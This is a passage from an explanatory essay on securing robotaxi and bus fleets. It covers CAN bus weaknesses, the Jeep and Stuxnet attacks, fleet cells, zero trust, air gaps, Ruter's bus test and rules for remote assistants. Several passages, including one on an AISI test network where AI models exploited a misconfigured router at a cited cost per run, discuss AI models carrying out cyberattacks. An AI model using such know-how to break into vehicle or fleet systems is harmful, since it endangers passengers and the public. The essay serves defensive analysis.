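Older cars had almost none of these boundaries. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that control the engine, brakes, doors and other parts. ECUs need to exchange data. For example, the gearbox ECU may signal the engine ECU to reduce torque during a gear change. In the 1980s Bosch developed the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which lets many ECUs communicate over one shared pair of wires instead of a separate cable for each connection.

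Every ECU on the bus receives every message. A message starts with a number that identifies its content, such as wheel speed, but standard CAN cannot verify which unit sent the message. Any unit can therefore send a false wheel speed that the others will treat as real. The number also sets the message's priority, so a unit that constantly sends high-priority messages can crowd out the rest. The bus was a reasonable design for a sealed car whose parts all came from one manufacturer. But USENIX (2015), the computing association, published an article pointing out that modern cars had many entry points to these buses, which exposed "almost complete control" of the vehicle.

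In 2022, thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 using a device that looked like a JBL speaker and attacked the car's CAN bus (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*). Wiemer and Wagner (2026, *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN*) conclude from such thefts that access to a car's outlying wiring is enough to impersonate a trusted ECU.

Carmakers can use Secure Onboard Communication to add a cryptographic code to each important message, but a classic CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data, which leaves little room for the code. Wiemer and Wagner, who work for Bosch and its software subsidiary ETAS, see another problem in the setup work, which grows with the number of protected signals and is approaching the limit of what carmakers can maintain by hand.

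A gateway splits the vehicle's bus into several, perhaps one for entertainment, one for doors and lights, and one for the engine and brakes, and passes only messages on an approved list between them. For instance, the radio can receive the car's speed to adjust its volume, but the gateway drops any brake command from the radio's bus. This protection depends on the gateway's own software, as the 2015 Jeep hack showed.

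### The Jeep Cherokee

Critics had dismissed attacks on the CAN bus because the attacker had to be physically close to the car. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) answered this objection with a remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They got in through the dashboard unit, which contained the radio and a cellular connection. A gateway chip prevented that unit from sending messages directly to the CAN bus, but the chip accepted new software without checking where it came from, so the researchers installed their own. After further work, they could affect the steering and brakes.

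In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019), Miller recalls being able to reach any of 1.4 million vehicles across the United States from a living room, if the vehicle was switched on. The manufacturer, FCA US, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2015), cited flaws in the radios that could give outsiders access to "certain networked vehicle control systems". According to FCA US's *Statement* (2015), the company knew of no injuries and had blocked the remote access within the cellular network on 23 July, a day before announcing the recall. This block was also segmentation, applied from outside the car, and it required no action by owners or dealers.

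Miller thinks that if the gateway had verified its code, the attack would have been so much harder that the two researchers would probably have stopped at the radio. That is good evidence that a well-protected boundary can discourage skilled people, but weaker evidence about attackers with more money or with AI models that keep trying. Miller also notes that they attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and it never reported anything unusual to the manufacturer.

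Carmakers have since strengthened the gateway. After researchers at China's Keen Security Lab attacked a Tesla Model S in 2016, also by reprogramming its gateway, Tesla made the gateway accept only software with the company's digital signature. Miller complained in 2019 that nobody outside the industry could find out how many other manufacturers had done the same. UN Regulation 155, which has since come into force, does not require manufacturers to publish their designs.

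Robotaxi companies can also remove entry points that a private car needs. According to The Register's *Say what you will about self-driving cars* (2018), Miller and Valasek argued at a conference that year that a taxi needs neither a Bluetooth link to its sound system nor exposed data ports, and that returning to a depot limits the time outsiders have with its computers. They closed by warning that most autonomous cars of the time were ordinary cars with sensors and computers added, and that a flaw in the ordinary car might give an attacker a way around the new equipment.

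### Domains, zones of the car and safety functions

As cars gained electronics, manufacturers began to group ECUs into domains by function, such as entertainment, engine and driver assistance, each with its own controller and often its own type of network. Newer designs group them by location. *Deterministic Task Scheduling in In-Vehicle Networks for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) describes these "zonal" cars, in which sensors and actuators connect to a nearby controller and a fast backbone joins the controllers to a powerful central computer. This arrangement saves wiring and makes updates easier. "Zone" here means a physical area of the car, whereas in IEC 62443 it means a group of equipment with the same protection needs.

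Wiring devices by location can conflict with separating them by function. In Wiemer and Wagner's example car, a rear door module and a rear brake actuator connect to the same controller because they are close together. A domain design would have put them on separate wires. The zonal car has to separate them in software, with virtual networks (VLANs) whose labels determine where the switches may send traffic.

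Wiemer and Wagner use MACsec, an existing standard, to add a cryptographic check to every Ethernet link in the car. Each link has its own secret key, which the manufacturer installs at the factory. If a thief plugs a device into the wiring, the receiver drops its messages because the device lacks the key. Someone who takes over the door module has the key to that one link, but the VLAN rules keep the module's traffic away from the brake. MACsec provides the authentication that CAN lacks, at least on the parts of the network that use it.

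The arrangement is static, however. Each key lasts as long as its part, replacing a key takes a workshop visit or new software for the part, and nobody can query the whole car to see which units are currently connected. Wiemer and Wagner propose having the central computer manage keys and access rules while the car is in use, so that it could cut off a part that starts to misbehave. They assume that no attacker controls the central computer.

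A robotaxi's safety-critical functions may not be isolated from its other software. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) points out that a single central controller may run both, so the boundaries between them have to hold inside one machine. Sghaier and colleagues criticize earlier research for neglecting attacks that cross these boundaries, starting in the entertainment software and reaching a function such as collision avoidance.

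NIST notes that safety considerations may require physical separation where a software boundary would otherwise be enough. In a vehicle, this could mean a small emergency-braking controller that has its own processor and sensor and accepts no commands from the passenger screen or the back end. It would serve the same purpose as the tank's independent shut-off system. The manufacturer would have to pay for extra hardware and decide which controller has priority over the brakes, but an intruder in the central computer would no longer control every means of stopping the car.

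### Dividing the fleet into cells

All these measures limit an attack within one vehicle or one back end. An operator can also divide the fleet into cells, which are groups of vehicles with their own servers and credentials. Large cloud services use the same method so that one faulty server does not affect every customer.

An operator might divide 1,000 vehicles into 20 cells of 50. Each cell has its own dispatch server, and its vehicles accept orders only from that server. An intruder who takes over one server can strand or misdirect that cell's 50 vehicles. The other 950 reject the intruder's orders because the server lacks their credentials. Segmentation therefore reduces the number of vehicles exposed to a single break-in from 1,000 to 50.

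It stays there only if the cells share nothing else that can command the vehicles:

| What the cells share | What an intruder gains | Vehicles exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that commands vehicles | Control of one cell's server | 50 |
| One operator console for every four cells | The console's access to those cells | 200 |
| One operator console for all cells | The console's access to every cell | 1,000 |
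| One key for signing updates | The ability to make software that every vehicle accepts | 1,000 |
| One identity service | The ability to log in as staff of any cell | 1,000 |

The identity service, which confirms who staff are and what they may do, is the easiest of these to overlook. It sends nothing to the vehicles, so it may not appear on a diagram of the command link. But an intruder who controls it can create an account with access to all 20 cells and then use each cell's normal console. CISA's advice to keep office and plant logins separate also applies to logins for different cells.

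Dividing the fleet into cells leaves the average loss calculated earlier unchanged. If each of the 20 servers has a 0.001 chance of compromise in a given year, the operator still loses an average of one vehicle a year. It will lose at least one cell in about 2% of years, whereas a single server would be compromised in 0.1% of years. These losses are more frequent but small enough to handle. Fifty stranded cars are about half the number that stopped in Wuhan, though they could still block several roads if they were all in the same neighborhood. Mixing the cells across a city would spread the stopped cars out but make each cell's territory harder to manage.

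The running costs are harder to avoid. A company with 20 separate teams of remote assistants needs more people than one with a single team, because some teams will be idle while others have a queue. The operator could instead let one team serve all the cells but give each assistant temporary access to one cell at a time. CISA recommends this kind of access for staff with powerful accounts, as long as it does not delay them in an emergency. An intruder at a console would then need a new permission before moving to the next cell.

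Segmentation is harder to maintain in a larger fleet. At 50 cars per cell, Waymo's 4,000 cars would need 80 cells, and the 20,000 it plans for 2027 would need 400. That is too many sets of servers to set up by hand, so the operator would use an automated tool with administrator access to all of them. Unless the operator restricts that tool as tightly as the update key, an attacker who takes control of it could reach every cell.

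### What gets through the boundaries

A firewall can check a message's source, destination and type, but it usually cannot determine whether the message is appropriate. An order to drive to a certain address looks the same whether it comes from a dispatcher or an intruder on the dispatch server. The false orders sent to Yandex's taxi drivers in 2022 were of this kind. The operator can set simple limits on a conduit, such as a maximum number of stop orders per minute. A low limit would catch a mass stop, but it would also delay the operator when a fire requires it to halt or divert many vehicles.

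Cloud computing weakens the separation between levels. The tank's levels corresponded to different machines, often in different rooms. A fleet's dispatch, maps and update servers may all be virtual machines in one cloud account, where the boundary between them is a setting that an administrator can change from a web page. An intruder with that administrator's login doesn't need to break through each level in turn. NIST acknowledges that wireless networks and cloud services have made traditional perimeters less distinct.

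Segmentation can also fail without an intruder, because people misconfigure it. CISA lists misconfigured VLANs and overly permissive rules among the causes, and recommends that organizations check their boundaries continuously instead of only when they set them up. Even AISI's hardened Zero Energy network had such an error, the misconfigured router that gave the AI models a head start.

If all 20 cells run the same dispatch program, a flaw that lets an intruder into one cell works on the rest. The cells' separate keys still force the intruder to repeat the attack, which used to be a considerable obstacle but is now a smaller one. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy was $168. At that price, 20 full break-ins would cost $3,360, and the attacker could run them at the same time. Attacks on real servers would cost more because defenders would be watching, but labor cost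 alone no longer protects the other cells once one has been breached.

An operator could in theory run different software in different cells. This is expensive for dispatch servers and close to impractical for driving software, because the operator would have to develop several complete driving systems and test the safety of each. A more realistic benefit of cells is that the operator can send new software to one cell first and detect a faulty or malicious release before it reaches the others.

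### Zero trust and its costs

Conventional segmentation lets anyone already inside a zone move around fairly freely. Zero trust architecture instead requires separate authorization for each request, whether it comes from the internet or from the next server in the rack, and reconsiders permissions as conditions change.

Wiemer and Wagner describe the three parts that NIST's general zero-trust standard prescribes. A policy engine decides whether to allow a request, a policy administrator turns the decision into settings, and an enforcement point next to the protected resource applies them. Suppose a remote assistant tells a robotaxi to drive around a parked van. Conventional segmentation lets the order through because it came from the assistance zone. With zero trust, the policy engine also checks the assistant's identity, the state of the computer in use, whether the assistant is on shift,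 and whether this particular car has asked for help. An intruder who has taken over a neighboring console fails at least one of these checks, unless the car has asked for help and the intruder has the login of the person assigned to that car.

Zero trust works well against an intruder moving between machines, and helps somewhat in protecting cloud back ends, because its checks don't depend on where the network's edge is. It does little against an authorized employee who gives a harmful order, or against a flaw in the software that does the checking.

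CISA warns that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to industrial equipment is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many controllers are too old or too simple for the checks, and NIST suggests concentrating on Levels 3 and above. A fleet has an advantage because its servers and vehicles are newer than most factories' controllers, but a brake command still cannot wait for a server's approval. Inside the vehicle, fast checks on each link, like those Wiemer and Wagner propose, are more suitable than a separate decision on every message.

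Identity checks use network capacity. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) simulated vehicles that prove their identities to one another by radio. The larger messages this required reduced the rate of successful reception by about 7.5% in cities and by 29% on a highway with 300 vehicles per kilometer. The paper describes the overhead as minimal, but a 29% reduction is hard to consider minimal if the messages are meant to prevent collisions. The effect on a command link should be smaller because a back end sends each vehicle far fewer messages than nearby vehicles exchange.

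Encryption can hide an intruder's traffic from the operator's monitoring tools. For industrial equipment, CISA generally prefers digital signatures, which prove where a message came from but leave it readable. It adds that with signatures, an expired certificate need not halt operations. Fleets can't follow this advice completely because their video shows passengers and passers-by and needs encryption for privacy.

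The most serious drawback is a new dependency on the policy engine and identity service. If every request needs approval, an outage of either one can leave staff unable to help any vehicle. CISA therefore calls for emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks, with short lifespans and strict auditing, but these accounts are also attractive targets for theft. An operator that uses cells has to give each one its own policy engine, identity service and emergency accounts, or a failure in the shared ones will again affect all 1,000 vehicles.

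## Air gaps and why a commanded fleet can have only partial ones

Firewalls, gateways and policy engines run on software that people can misconfigure or break into. An air gap avoids this problem because it leaves no connection to filter. An intruder on the internet cannot reach an air-gapped machine, even with a stolen password and an AI model running repeated attacks for hours.

However, an air gap does not stop people from carrying files to the machine. The heated tank's controller sometimes needs a new program, and an engineer may bring it on a laptop or a USB stick, along with anything else stored on the device.

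### How Stuxnet crossed the gap

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Journalists have attributed the attack to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it.

Stuxnet spread on USB sticks and could infect a Windows computer as soon as someone opened the stick's folder. It also hid in the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, so it spread when they moved those files between computers. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organizations in Iran. Another security company, Kaspersky, later named the five, most of which worked in industrial automation. The attackers could infect these contractors, which were easier to reach than the plant, and wait for someone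 to carry Stuxnet inside. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had also helped to deliver an early version in person.

Inside the plant, the program looked for controllers attached to a particular arrangement of equipment and left all others alone. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while replaying recordings of normal readings, so the operators saw nothing wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the program may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

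The air gap still made the attack much harder. The attackers could not count on sending instructions to the program once it was inside, so they had to build in every decision beforehand, which took detailed knowledge of the plant. AI models can now do much of the programming cheaply, but someone still has to learn how the plant works and get the program into the building. The gap also makes defense harder, because security patches have to come in on the same laptops and USB sticks and often arrive late.

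### Letting data out and nothing in

Many plant operators want to send measurements to the office without giving the office a path to the controllers. A data diode does this with hardware. The usual optical version has a light source on the plant side, a light detector on the office side, and a fiber between them. The office side has no transmitter, so no software flaw or stolen password can make data flow backward.

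Most network software relies on the receiver to confirm what it gets, so a computer on each side of the diode has to imitate the missing half of the exchange. The sender often transmits everything more than once, since the receiver cannot request a lost message again.

In a robotaxi, the diode would sit between the driving computer and the telematics unit. The unit's modem could still exchange signals with phone masts, as any cellular connection requires, but nothing it received would reach the driving computer.

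| Fleet function | With an outbound-only diode |
|---|---|
| Position, battery and fault reports | Works |
| Live video for staff | Works |
| Trip assignment | Fails |
| Remote assistance | The car can ask for help but cannot receive an answer |
| Orders to avoid an area | Fails |
| Emergency stop from the back end | Fails |
| Over-the-air updates | Fails |

If all of a car's traffic went through a data diode that let data out but not in, staff could watch the car block a fire engine but could not command it to move. An operator could still use a diode for part of the traffic. If the car's diagnostic data went to the manufacturer through one, the manufacturer could monitor wear on its parts without gaining a path back into the car. Most manufacturers want that path, though, because they also use it for updates.

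### The bus in the mine

Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and Akershus, investigated this kind of manufacturer access in 2025. It tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Bus-News reports that the test was called "Lion Cage" and took place at Franzefoss in Sandvika, near Oslo. A photograph in Newsday shows the Yutong bus there on 14 August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the team drove the buses inside a mine to cut off external signals.

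In *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Ruter reports that the VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, so it considered that bus "not that interesting." The Yutong bus could, and the manufacturer had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. A Romanian SIM card made the control system for the battery and power supply accessible over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it inoperable. The cameras had no internet connection, so the bus could not send their images.

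Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them. Such a flaw might give an outsider the manufacturer's access, whatever the manufacturer's intentions.

The test is evidence that access was possible, but not that anyone misused it. Ruter did not report shutting down the bus remotely, and according to EVMagz, it later called the risk theoretical and said it knew of no incidents. The comparison is also weak evidence about Chinese and European buses in general, because the Dutch bus was three years older. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that newer European models, such as the Mercedes eIntouro, also have over-the-air updates.

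Yutong called remote control "technically impossible." It said that the telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that over-the-air updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Part of this reply doesn't address Ruter's point, since a bus without power stops whether or not anyone can reach its steering. But Yutong and Ruter also disagree about whether the mobile connection reaches the power controls, which only an independent examination of the bus could settle.

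Ruter's countermeasures take advantage of the bus's loosely integrated systems and the single outside connection to its critical functions, which make those functions easy to isolate. Ruter is developing firewalls to keep control local, and it can delay incoming data so that staff can inspect an update before the bus receives it. Staff may miss a harmful function that looks like ordinary code, and the delay also holds up urgent security fixes.

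Operators can also remove the SIM card, which cuts off the bus's data connection without affecting how it drives, according to Pelican, Yutong's British dealer (routeone, *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports*, 2025). That comes close to a real air gap, and it is practical because a human driver knows the route and can deal with a closed road. But in *ITS Norway mener*, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue that adding or removing one SIM card does not solve the security problem. Tjomsland worked on the Lion Cage project.

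A robotaxi could not pick up its next passenger without its SIM card. Ruter compares today's buses to a car from 2016. It expects the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy, so it wants protections in place before the next generation arrives.

### Government reviews after the test

Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, agreed that the weakness was not specific to one country's products. In its August 2026 consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, it said that similar vulnerabilities could affect all kinds of modern buses, including non-electric ones. It also thought it unlikely that Chinese actors would directly attack their own country's vehicle brands.

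The ministry worried more about concentration. The national roads agency estimated that, without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses would come from countries outside its security partnerships by 2033. One attack on a supplier, or one decision to withhold spare parts, could then take a large share of the buses out of service. The ministry proposed guidance encouraging counties to buy a substantial share from partner countries and to use several manufacturers. This limits how many vehicles one failure can affect, as dividing a fleet into cells does.

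It is still an open question in Norway whether a modern bus can do without its connection for long. In *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), the transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) told the roads agency to study whether this is possible and what the consequences would be, and to report by 1 February 2027.

Denmark's civil protection agency looked at the issue before Ruter published its results. Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a Copenhagen city document, includes the agency's letter to Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company. The agency knew of no case in which anyone had disabled an electric bus remotely. But it advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component that many buses share could allow an attack on the whole fleet. Chinese manufacturers had built 420 of the 613 buses that Movia needed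 for a normal weekday.

In September 2026, Movia released an assessment by the consulting firm EY that gave Movia no documented reason to single out Chinese buses as riskier. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. Its assessment therefore cannot refute a physical test like Ruter's. Movia still plans to seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reports.

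The British government considers the risk managed, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter from the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, to a parliamentary committee (*Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses*, 2026). Yutong built about 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, and technicians update its buses only in workshops or garages.

### What partial gaps cost

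Workshop-only updates prevent a malicious release from reaching a whole fleet within minutes. If an operator has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 depot bays, and each update by cable takes half an hour, technicians can update 40 cars an hour. If the new software causes problems immediately, they can stop after the first few dozen cars. But a good update also takes 25 hours of continuous work to reach every car. If it fixes a dangerous flaw, the operator has to take the remaining cars off the road or let them drive with the flaw until they are updated. A malicious program that waits before it acts, as Stuxnet could, may still get into every car. The workshop's laptops would then carry it across the air gap, as contractors' computers did in Iran.

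Singapore faces this conflict with its public buses. In the Ministry of Transport's *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026), the acting transport minister says authorized staff update the buses by cable at the depot, after the transport authority approves each change. But the minister also calls over-the-air updates necessary for prompt patching, and the authority is studying how to introduce them safely.

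A ban on wireless updates may leave a vehicle connected, since its modem may still send diagnostics or let the operator warm up the bus before a shift. Turning updates off in a setting also gives less protection than leaving out the modem. A minister told the ACT Legislative Assembly in Australia that over-the-air updates are disabled on Canberra's Yutong buses and have never been enabled. An attacker with enough access might be able to change that setting, but could not add a modem to a bus without one.

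Mines and ports can use private radio networks with their own masts and servers. Staff can then dispatch vehicles, stop them and send them patches without connecting them directly to the public internet. This works only where vehicles stay within range of the masts, and the isolation is only partial. Rio Tinto, for example, supervises autonomous trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 km away, so at least one link has to leave the site. Suppliers may want another for maintenance, and someone outside the fence can still jam the radio.

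A robotaxi could instead connect only when parked at its depot, where it would download its trips, maps and software. This would prevent an intruder in the back end from redirecting the car during a trip, but the operator could not redirect it either, passengers could not book a ride from the street, and the car could not get remote help. A less strict version keeps the command link open on the road but installs new software only when the car is parked. This preserves remote help and prevents an update from interrupting the driving software while the car is moving, although a harmful update could still take effect on the next trip.

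In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces began using fiber-guided drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian forces soon did the same. These drones unwind a very thin optical fiber as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands one way and video the other. Radio jamming doesn't affect the connection, and the enemy has no radio signal to locate. The pilot can also still call off an attack. However, the spool adds weight, the fiber can snag or break, and the range is typically only 10 to 20 km. Each drone also needs its own fiber and usually its own pilot, so the method is a poor model for a fleet with one back end.

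Other drones fly a mission that a crew loads before launch. The Shahed-type drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities originally flew to fixed coordinates without a command link. Jammers had no command signal to block, but the crew could not recall a drone or change its target. The drones still used satellite navigation, and Ukrainian forces diverted many of them with false satellite signals. Russia has since added radio links to some, which suggests that its forces value in-flight control enough to risk jamming.

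| Arrangement | What it blocks | Patches | Remote stop | Oversight during a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop-only updates | Software sent over the internet | Slower | Kept | Kept |
| Private site network | Direct access from the internet | Kept | Kept on site | Kept on site |
| Link open only when parked | Orders during a trip | Only at the depot | Lost | Lost |
| Fiber-guided drone | Radio jamming and forged radio commands | Before launch | Kept until the fiber breaks | Kept, with one pilot per drone |
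| Preloaded mission | Orders after launch | Before launch | Lost | Lost |

Combining measures can restore some of the functions that each one removes. A robotaxi that accepts orders only when parked could still send its position and video through a data diode while driving. The operator would then know about a problem immediately but would have to send a person to deal with it.

### Separation by supplier

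Governments can also leave the link open and restrict who supplies the equipment and software behind it. The US Commerce Department did this in a January 2025 final rule on connected vehicles, which restricts connectivity equipment and automated-driving software with ties to China or Russia. Ma (2026), in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, reports that the software restrictions apply from the 2027 model year and the hardware restrictions from 2030.

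The rule is already affecting sales. Bea (2026), in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, reported on 1 December that Ford and other affected companies had requested authorization for their vehicles. Ford wants to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV built in China. According to Ma, Ford says it develops the car's software in the United States but installs it in China, so the car needs approval. Stuxnet gives some reason to care where software is installed, since its makers used engineers' own files and tools to reach the controllers. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, reports that proposed legislation would go further by limiting Chinese ownership, which could affect carmakers based elsewhere.

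Excluding a supplier makes it harder for that supplier's government to misuse an update. Norway's security authority thinks the opportunity for such misuse is greatest when nearly the whole supply chain, and especially its last stages, lies in a country outside Norway's security partnerships. But the rule does not isolate a vehicle from anyone else, and it would not have prevented the break-ins at Tesla, Kia and Subaru, where researchers used flaws in the companies' own systems. As issued in 2025, it also covered only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 metric tons), which left out heavy driverless trucks and city buses like the one in the Norwegian mine.

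This kind of separation also costs buyers money. Movia estimated that choosing European-made electric buses over Chinese ones in future contracts would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year, according to EconoTimes. Permitting fewer suppliers could also make operators more dependent on those that remain, a concentration that Norway's ministry is trying to avoid.

### Without a second opinion

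The command link carries information that a vehicle may not be able to get by itself. Suppose a robotaxi approaches a flooded underpass at night, and its software classifies the still water as wet asphalt. If the car is connected, it may already have an order to avoid the underpass, because another car reported the flood or the city closed the road. A remote assistant who sees the video might also recognize the water. A car without a link has only its own sensors and the map it loaded at the depot. If its sensors are wrong or have been spoofed, nobody can remotely correct the mistake or stop the car.

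## Who may command the vehicles, and how commands are checked

A vehicle that keeps its command link can receive a correction when its sensors are wrong. It can also receive a forged order, so it needs to check who sent each message and whether that sender is allowed to give the order. The check should be stricter for messages that can have larger effects.

### From advice to new software

The messages on a command link differ in how many decisions they take away from the on-board software. This table ranks them from the least authority to the most:

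| Message | What it changes | What the on-board software still decides | Possible harm if forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The answer to one question, or a suggested path | Whether to follow it, and all driving | A car drives on when it should wait |
| New destination | The trip | The route and all driving | Cars crowd one address, or a truck delivers its cargo to a thief |
| Area to avoid | Which streets the car may use | Other routes and all driving | A district loses its service |
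| Stop | Whether the trip continues | At most, where to stop | Blocked roads |
| Remote driving | Steering, speed and braking | Only the limits built into the function | A collision |
| Map change | What the software assumes about a road | All driving, but from false assumptions | Every car makes the same error in the same place |
| Software update | The software itself | Only what the new code allows | Anything the vehicle can physically do |

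This ranking is for a single vehicle. A stop order ranks below remote driving, but an intruder can send it to 1,000 cars at once, whereas remote driving requires a person at the controls of each car. Updates are the most dangerous both to a single vehicle and to the fleet, and they can replace the code that checks all the other messages.

### What companies let their remote staff do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how their remote assistants work. His office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* on their answers.

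Most of the companies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither employees nor outsiders can drive one remotely. Omitting the function is safer than protecting it with a password, although an attacker who could install software might add it.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

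Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. When it had just over 3,000 cars, that was roughly 43 cars per assistant. The assistants wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars, and the system assigns each request to someone with the right certification. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

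The companies also described how they protect the consoles. Waymo and Tesla require staff to log in with both a password and a hardware device. Waymo limits each account to the tools its user has trained for, and staff cannot change those permissions. Tesla's software assigns operators to cars, so operators cannot choose which car they connect to. May Mobility's system blocks expired or unauthorized commands. These are the companies' own descriptions, although the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program in 2025, and Waymo says the audit included cybersecurity.

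Markey's office also collected figures for latency, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not published |
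| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about 4 meters in that time, and one at Tesla's 10 mph limit travels about 1.3 meters. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance. Latency probably matters less there. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the time a person needs to look and answer, takes "a matter of seconds," so an extra tenth of a second from Manila adds little. The larger problem is that the street can change while the assistant is still looking at it.

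All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo and May Mobility told Markey that the figures were confidential business information. The figures would help in judging security, because each request for help would give an impostor at a console a chance to mislead a car.

### The school bus in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the assistant had been looking at outdated images.

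On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

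Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US license or had received outdated images. Neither explanation fits well, because the assistant worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and both the car and the bus were standing still.

The type of advice is a more likely explanation. Waymo's letter describes software that refuses unsafe paths, for instance by waiting when a cyclist is about to enter one. But the path past the bus may well have been clear. It was unsafe because of the bus's signals, and the car had requested a person's help with those signals, presumably because its software could not interpret them with confidence. On-board software can reject a path that leads into an obstacle, but it has little basis for rejecting a person's answer to a question it could not resolve.

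This is an inference, since the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Bad advice may also explain only some of the school-bus incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Waymo recalled its software over the incidents in December 2025, and federal regulators have since opened an inquiry into 2,895 of its vehicles because most of the incidents happened after the fix.

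An impostor could exploit the same weakness by giving wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. The attack would be slow because it works only when a car requests help, but it would be hard to notice. Waymo logs every answer, so an auditor could compare an assistant's error rate with their colleagues' rates.

Taking away the assistants' influence would also have drawbacks. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

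### California's rules

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, every remote driver needs a permit from the department and must have held a driver's license for the previous three years. Remote assistants need a valid license, but no permit, and may answer only the types of request for which they are trained and certified. The department confirmed to the California Assembly Transportation Committee that this license can be foreign, so remote assistance can continue from abroad (the committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

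In California, remote drivers and assistants must both be able to immobilize a vehicle and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. A company there therefore cannot eliminate the risk of forged stop orders by leaving out the remote stop, the way Aurora left out remote driving.

Emergency officials can also give orders that affect a whole fleet. A 2024 law, AB 1777, lets them send an "emergency geofencing message," which tells a company to keep its vehicles out of an area. The message can identify the area by an address, an intersection or coordinates. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message. A company whose vehicles enter anyway can have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize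 Trucks and Transit* (2026).

A fire commander needs this power, but it also lets an impostor move a fleet without breaking into anything. The definition of the message allows "commonly available communication methods" and does not mention proof of the sender's identity. Emergency response officials include dispatchers, police officers and firefighters, so a company may have to recognize thousands of legitimate senders. After an official gives notice of wanting to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to set up the arrangement, and it could use that time to agree with the agency on accounts, codes or a number to call back. Two minutes is enough time to call a known number, but not to investigate much.

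### Checking an order step by step

Inside the company's own system, cryptography can do most of the checking. Suppose a dispatcher orders car 412 to return to its depot.

The operator first gives each car its own secret key and stores a copy on the back end. Unlike the keys built into Unitree's robots, one car's key can't be used against any other car.

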